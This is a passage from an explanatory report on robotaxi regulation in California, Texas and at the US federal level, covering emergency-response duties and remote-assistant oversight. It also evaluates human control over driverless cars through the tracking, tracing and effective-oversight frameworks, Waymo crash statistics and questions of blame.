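Remote staff may not move a car during a traffic stop or inspection unless a police officer directs it. Companies have much more discretion over other stops, but their permit applications must describe how they will deal with a car in a minimal risk condition and who will do what. A company could require a person's approval after every collision, as Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash, or propose a different procedure.

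### What emergency services can demand in California

Under the same state law, police officers, firefighters and dispatchers can reach a company through a dedicated phone line or a two-way voice link in the car. A person must answer either one within 30 seconds.

If Waymo's staff had answered each of the dispatchers' 31 calls during the San Francisco blackout within 30 seconds, the total wait would have been at most about 15 minutes. But the law's 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, and there is no legal deadline for moving the car afterwards.

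Whoever answers the phone must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Taken literally, this means one person would have to know what thousands of cars are doing. The DMV's rules more realistically refer to awareness of "the autonomous vehicle", which a person could gain by viewing that car's camera feeds and position on a screen.

The person must also be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The "or" makes it unclear whether a company needs all three abilities or only one. An employee who can only immobilise the car is little help to an official who wants a lane cleared. If the car has manual controls or another override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice-link and override requirements.

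An official can also keep a whole fleet away from a place by sending an emergency geofencing message, which works as follows:

1. The official tells the company that they want to use the system, and the company has 30 business days to provide everything needed.
2. In an emergency, the official sends a message that identifies a location, for example by an address, a junction or coordinates, and states how long cars should stay away.
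3. Within two minutes, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The official can extend the period if necessary.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the direction, not to clearing the area. A car at 30 km/h travels a kilometre in two minutes, so it could reach a fire 500 metres away before the company had to redirect it. Cars already in the area may be stuck in traffic.

California's DMV first proposed broader wording but narrowed it in response to complaints that the draft went further than state law, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The narrower duty is easier to enforce because a company can control when it sends a command but not whether the road ahead is clear. Requiring companies to report how long the cars took to leave would have given the public more useful information.

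Geofencing works better around a burning building than for a police traffic break, which moves along a freeway. It also applies only to emergencies, defined as sudden and unexpected events, so cars rely on the company's maps and their own sensors to handle ordinary roadworks.

Each company must also publish a plan for emergency services and review it at least once a year. The plan must explain how to tell when the car is driving itself, turn off self-driving, disconnect the power and remove the car from the road. Waymo's, Tesla's and Zoox's guides for emergency responders contain much of this information, though the steps differ between companies.

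### The law that takes effect in 2028

Before SB 1246, the latest state law, companies in California had no duty to send anyone to a stranded or crashed car, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), an article for an association of Californian cities that supported the law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028.

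The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), introduces "local incident technicians". A company must send one immediately if a car is blocking traffic or needs help on site, or if an official requests one. Traffic and parking officers will also be able to request one. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the car by hand or tow it.

For cars without a steering wheel and pedals, such as the Cybercab and Zoox's taxis, remote staff must be able to put the car in neutral so that officials can push it, move it as officials direct, or turn it off until officials allow it to continue. The DMV may not permit a car that fails to comply. This partly addresses the problem that an officer cannot get in and drive such a car away, but the options are again joined by "or", so remote staff may need to be able to do only one of the three.

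SB 1246 also addresses several of the failures in the San Francisco blackout. If a shared fault disables many cars, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the cars are and what condition they are in. It must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions in its plans, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request.

The company's own hazard analysis therefore helps determine how large a surge its communications must handle. The earlier example of 1,000 cars in a blackout would require about 170 agents working at once. A company that planned for only 70 sessions might technically meet the capacity requirement and still have a long queue. It would then breach the duty to respond immediately, unless a wider telecommunications failure had cut off the cars.

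| Time limit | What it covers | What can still take longer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Answering an official's call | Moving the car |
| 2 minutes | Directing the fleet away from an area | The cars leaving the area |
| 2 minutes, from July 2028 | Acknowledging a geofencing message | The cars leaving the area |
| 30 minutes, from July 2028 | Removing a car that obstructs an emergency, before a possible fine of $10,000 | Nothing, but the clock starts only when an official requests a technician |

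Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* links the fines to cases such as the Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin. That blockage lasted less than three minutes, so this fine would not have applied even in California. It might have applied to the long wait for the Waymo stranded near a grass fire on Interstate 280, but only if officers had asked for a technician and then waited more than half an hour. Cities can separately seek up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or report a fleet-wide fault. A court may consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

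SB 1246 also requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The legislature declares in the bill's opening findings that anyone "providing remote input" should be in the country because of latency. But the binding section covers only remote drivers, so it doesn't stop Waymo from using remote assistants in the Philippines.

### Texas and the federal government

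Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. The new rules require companies to get a licence and prepare emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

The US has no equivalent national duty yet. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, reports that the US Department of Transportation published a strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026, two months after NHTSA's warning letter to developers. The strategy creates no binding obligations, but the department used it to announce a first step towards performance standards for automated driving systems.

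H.R. 10033, a bill introduced in Congress in August, would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and standard guides for responders. It would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how driverless cars support emergency work. The lawyers think Congress is unlikely to act on it this session, though it could become part of a later transport law.

### A named person, but how many cars?

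The laws are much more precise about who can do the remote work than about their working conditions. California bars people convicted of drink-driving in the past ten years from working as remote drivers, and requires companies to assess the risk of fatigue. Companies must also describe how they decide how many remote assistants to have available, but the rules don't set a number of cars per assistant.

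The rules set no limit on the latency between a company's cars and its remote assistants, but the company's safety case must include the average and maximum latencies, along with its tests of whether the system can handle them. The DMV will therefore receive the worst-case figures that several companies withheld from Senator Markey.

Kröger and Brettin find a similar imbalance in Europe. Some rules describe remote operators' qualifications in great detail but leave their tasks vague. An operator may have to look after several cars at once and deal with a sudden emergency after hours with little to do. They think even well-trained operators are likely to make mistakes in these conditions.

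Companies have argued that detailed rules would not fit the way they work. During the California DMV's consultations, the industry objected that the draft requirements for remote staff did not match its standards, and the department changed its definitions to follow SAE's. According to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the DMV also dropped a proposed permit for remote assistants, who need only a valid driving licence and the company's training. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom says it wants technical supervision to be practical for larger fleets and wants simpler procedures for extending the areas where cars may drive.

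The final text of SB 1246 sets no staffing ratio either. GovBuddy's summary describes a minimum of one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles, but this probably comes from an earlier version. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, criticised an earlier version for imposing rigid mandates when the DMV was about to finish rules that had been through three rounds of public comment.

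The objection is stronger against a staffing ratio than against a maximum response time, which firefighters at the scene can check for themselves.

California has postponed deciding how quickly a technician should reach a car. The DMV must adopt guidelines by July 2028 that take into account the type of road, the seriousness of the incident and the number of the company's cars in the area. Companies will then have to report their response times every quarter, and the DMV will publish summaries for each company.

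## Do these features amount to human control?

No single feature puts a person in full control of a driverless car. Together, the features give people strong control over what engineers and officials can decide in advance, but much weaker control over a sudden event that the car misreads. Researchers have proposed two tests that help show where people have control and where they lack it. The first is whether a machine's actions reflect human reasons, and the second is whether the person overseeing the machine can really reduce the risk.

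### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to remain responsible for the use of force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing, and begins to apply them to driverless cars.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would behave differently if they were different. One example of failure is an image-recognition program that told wolves from huskies only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A driverless car that treats a patrol car merely as an obstacle has a similar weakness. It stays behind the patrol car when there is no room to pass,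 but may try to pass when there is room, even if the officers want to hold back all traffic.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to realise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to commanders, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon.

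A car can pass this test without anyone watching it. The car may be responding to the reasons of designers or legislators, so a speed cap set months earlier can count as control. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may have very little control. Changing the surroundings can also help, since a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists separate from cars.

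Passing the test does not make a system good, however. A company that knowingly chose a dangerously short following distance would be in control of its cars and to blame for the crashes that resulted.

### Effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account, a person oversees a system effectively only if they have all of the following:

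- **Causal power:** they can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, and about what each possible action would do.
- **Self-control:** they can make a decision and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. The researchers' own example of failure is a job watching a fleet of driverless vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
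- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for what happens if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Effective oversight also requires the right intentions. All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

A person can have access to the controls without knowing enough to use them. In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) point to the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Faulty sensors gave wrong data to a new automatic system, and the pilots did not know that Boeing had installed it.

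### Four people who might be in control

The table applies the four conditions for effective oversight to a passenger, a remote assistant, an engineer and a regulator.

| | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger with a stop button | Can request a stop, but the software usually picks the place | Sees the road, but may not know what the car has detected | May be asleep, and has no duty to watch | Usually wants a safe trip |
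| Remote assistant | Great when the car sends a question, otherwise small | Has live and recorded video, but joins the scene late | Good if the car can wait, worse under time pressure | Wants to be right, but may also have to be quick |
| Engineer who sets the following distance | Affects every car on every trip | Knows the formula, but not tomorrow's roads | Has months to decide | Must balance safety against comfort and traffic flow |
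| Regulator who withdraws permission | Can end a whole type of driving | Depends heavily on what the company reports | Has time, within legal procedures | Protects the public, under pressure from several sides |

A stop button helps the car respond to problems its sensors might miss, such as a passenger feeling sick or smelling smoke. But the car's behaviour does not trace back to the passenger, who knows little about what the car can do and never agreed to be responsible for it. Passengers should not have that responsibility, because they are paying for a ride, not taking on a safety job. A company therefore cannot use a stop button as its main evidence of human control.

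Calvert and colleagues include control-centre employees among the people to whom a car's actions might be traced. The case for tracing an action to a remote assistant is strongest when the assistant has trained for the question and the car can safely wait for an answer. It is weak when the software is confident but wrong, because the car then doesn't request help. California now requires every assistant to have a stop control, which lets the assistant stop the car but doesn't help them recognise when to do so.

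The form of the question put to the remote assistant also matters. Sterz and colleagues describe research in which people who saw a machine's answer first tended to favour it. One remedy is to let people judge the case before they see the answer. On this view, Waymo's question about the school bus in Austin was fairly good, because it was about a fact. Motional's and May Mobility's cars propose a plan and wait for approval, which is probably faster but makes it easier for the assistant to agree without checking carefully.

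Working conditions can also affect whether an assistant wants to oversee well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing such jobs, suggests that people are more likely to want to when the work is motivating and satisfying. Timing every answer could have the opposite effect.

The engineer's following-distance rule does well on tracking because the gap grows with speed, as a person who wanted to be able to stop would choose. The rule fails on ice that the car has not detected. Tracing is easiest when the rule contains a number that a particular person chose and can defend. If a neural network learned its following distance from examples, perhaps nobody chose the distance, and responsibility has to rest with whoever decided the network was ready for the road.

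Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's settings as oversight, but not engineering decisions in general, so their test for effective oversight is slightly awkward to apply to engineers. It fits an engineer who lengthens the required gap after a near miss better than one who wrote the original rule.

California's freeway ban works regardless of how Waymo's software classifies traffic cones, but regulators imposed it only after cars had driven into closed lanes, and they still depend on Waymo to explain why. They know the public will hold them responsible, although most of the technical understanding is inside the company.

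Responsibility can also get lost between these people. Waymo's engineers may expect an assistant to resolve what the software cannot, while the assistant expects the software to reject a bad answer. In the Austin school-bus case, neither the assistant nor the software caught the mistake. It is not public whether anyone at Waymo thought this way, but the arrangement resembles the gap in responsibility between programmers and commanders.

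Tracing becomes easier after a failure, because somebody then knows about the weakness. When Waymo's cars first entered a closed freeway lane in April 2026, its managers may not have foreseen it. By the time the cars returned to freeways in June, the managers knew it could happen and had judged the new software good enough. The cars' entries into closed lanes that autumn trace much more clearly to that judgement.

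### How often driverless cars crash

A car could fail both tests and still crash less often than a human driver. The best published comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

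The crashes were hard to compare because companies had to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They kept the "maybe" cases to avoid making the cars look safer than they were. That left 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

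Those Waymos had covered about 50 million miles. For human drivers, the researchers used police records of about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. They left out freeways because driverless Waymos did not use them at the time.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% confidence interval) |
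|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 0.08 | 0.54 | 15% (6–40%) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2–37%) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35–103%) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |

The overall difference is far too large to be chance, but some of the details are less certain. The result for cyclists rests on three Waymo crashes, and the interval for being hit from behind just includes equal rates. The advantage also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the Waymo rate was slightly higher, but the cars had only two crashes there.

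The study provides very little evidence about deaths. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, and Waymo had none. But drivers no safer than average would also drive that far without a fatal crash about a third of the time.

Empty cars complicate the injury figures, since 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside to get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect of empty cars using crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA. In its comparison, about 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, against 66% of those with human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap in severity, though occupied cars may also drive at different times and on different routes.

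Empty miles also complicate the crash rate. If half of the 50 million miles were empty, Waymo had about 2.6 crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is still below 4.06, but by a smaller margin. The fairest comparison would be with human taxi drivers, who also drive without passengers, but the necessary mileage figures are not available.

Both studies rely on descriptions the companies wrote. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes and checked its results against other fields in the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang thinks the wording of the descriptions influenced the model. Teoh and colleagues read the text themselves and required two of the three readers to agree, which should help, but they could not recover facts that a company had left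 out.

Critics also object that the human average includes old cars and drunk or distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that such comparisons mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data partly address these objections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymos had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. Waymo published that study, so it is less independent than the IIHS one.

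Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a car "safe". Their findings apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Does more human intervention make the cars safer?

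The crash rates cannot answer this question because they measure the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff. The Waymos in the IIHS study could request remote assistance throughout, and nobody outside the company knows how many crashes that assistance prevented or caused.

People who want less intervention can point to cases where a human made things worse, such as the wrong answer about the school bus and Tesla's five crashes under remote driving. People who want more can point to the monitor who stopped a Tesla before it met a reversing truck. A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong. A person who checks them corrects a share h of the wrong ones, but spoils a share f of the right ones. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

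e·h > (1 − e)·f

Suppose the software is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and a person corrects 90% of its errors but wrongly overrides one correct decision in 500. If the person checks everything, errors rise from 1 to about 2 per 1,000. Suppose instead that the person checks only cases where the software is unsure, and it would be wrong in 20% of those. Errors in those cases fall from 200 per 1,000 to about 22. This example uses invented figures and counts all errors as equally serious, but it supports having a person answer selected questions rather than approve every move.

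Some experimental evidence also supports this. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program decides alone when it finds only one plausible answer, and otherwise gives a person a short list to choose from. For certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting the person choose freely. But the method depends on the program estimating its own uncertainty correctly.

Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, defends this selective approach. He compares it to a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher, and argues that a car that recognises the limits of its competence is well designed. He also warns that waiting for a car that can handle everything would lead to more deaths, since about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. It is uncertain how many of those deaths driverless cars could prevent. The IIHS study is too small to provide an answer, and Waymo's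 figure of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse comes from the company itself.

Koopman objects that a good average can hide a dangerous gap in competence. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he writes that the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours, and that the company refused. By his rough estimate, the cars may have been ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. A person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. He suggests a points system for driverless cars, under which repeated dangerous driving would force a company to stop operating or accept narrower limits.

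Koopman also doubts that much can be learned about new software from past miles. The school-bus case supports his view. Waymo traced the problem to a software release in autumn 2025, after the period that the IIHS researchers studied, so no study of the earlier miles could have revealed it.

One reader replied to Koopman that a car that is worse in a few rare situations may still be the better choice if it prevents many more deaths and injuries overall. Similarly, Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the road-safety association GHSA, as saying that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not overreact to a single incident or viral video.

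This reply works well against a demand to ban driverless cars, but less well against a narrow restriction. At the human crash rate, the 50 million miles in the IIHS study would have produced about 203 crashes instead of 64, a difference of 139. If a tenth of those miles fell in school-bus hours and human drivers had taken them over, about 14 of the avoided crashes would have happened. The dispute is about whether protecting children at bus stops justifies that many additional crashes, and whether a smaller restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops, would protect them with fewer.

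### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that blame can fall on a person who had little control over what happened. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a column for the Observer, Naughton applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and Uber's safety driver in Tempe.

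The Uber case fits only in part, because the operator could have braked but was watching television. Still, blaming only the operator would hide Uber's decision to rely on one person's attention.

Remote assistants could end up in the same position. Waymo requires assistants who make a mistake to retrain, which is reasonable if the person was careless. But if the video was unclear, or the company should never have let a single answer release the car, retraining that person does not fix the cause. So far, most of the public criticism over the school buses has fallen on Waymo rather than its staff, so remote assistants do not yet seem to be taking the blame for the company.

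In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman argues that companies want the law to treat every crash as a possible product defect, so that no employee appears to have made a mistake. He calls this laundering human errors through the AI. Victims then have to bring a product liability case, which is expensive and hard to win. A negligence claim over a remote assistant's wrong answer might be simpler. It would not necessarily ruin the assistant financially, because American employers usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes at work.

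Koopman suggests that a Waymo might count as a Level 2 car for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help. That label would give Waymo's remote assistants a driver's duty to watch the road, even though they don't have a driver's controls. They could then take more of the blame for crashes they had little power to prevent.

People who are in charge in name only may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the outcome than those who had one. A company that wants its staff to feel responsible therefore has to give them real options, such as asking for a second opinion or keeping the car where it is.

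The conditions for effective oversight can help divide the blame fairly. In the Austin case, investigators would need to know what the assistant's screen showed, how long the assistant had to answer, and whether "not sure" was an option. If the flashing lights were clearly visible and the assistant was not rushed, the assistant deserves part of the blame. If not, more of it belongs to the managers who decided that one quick "No" was enough to send a car past a school bus.
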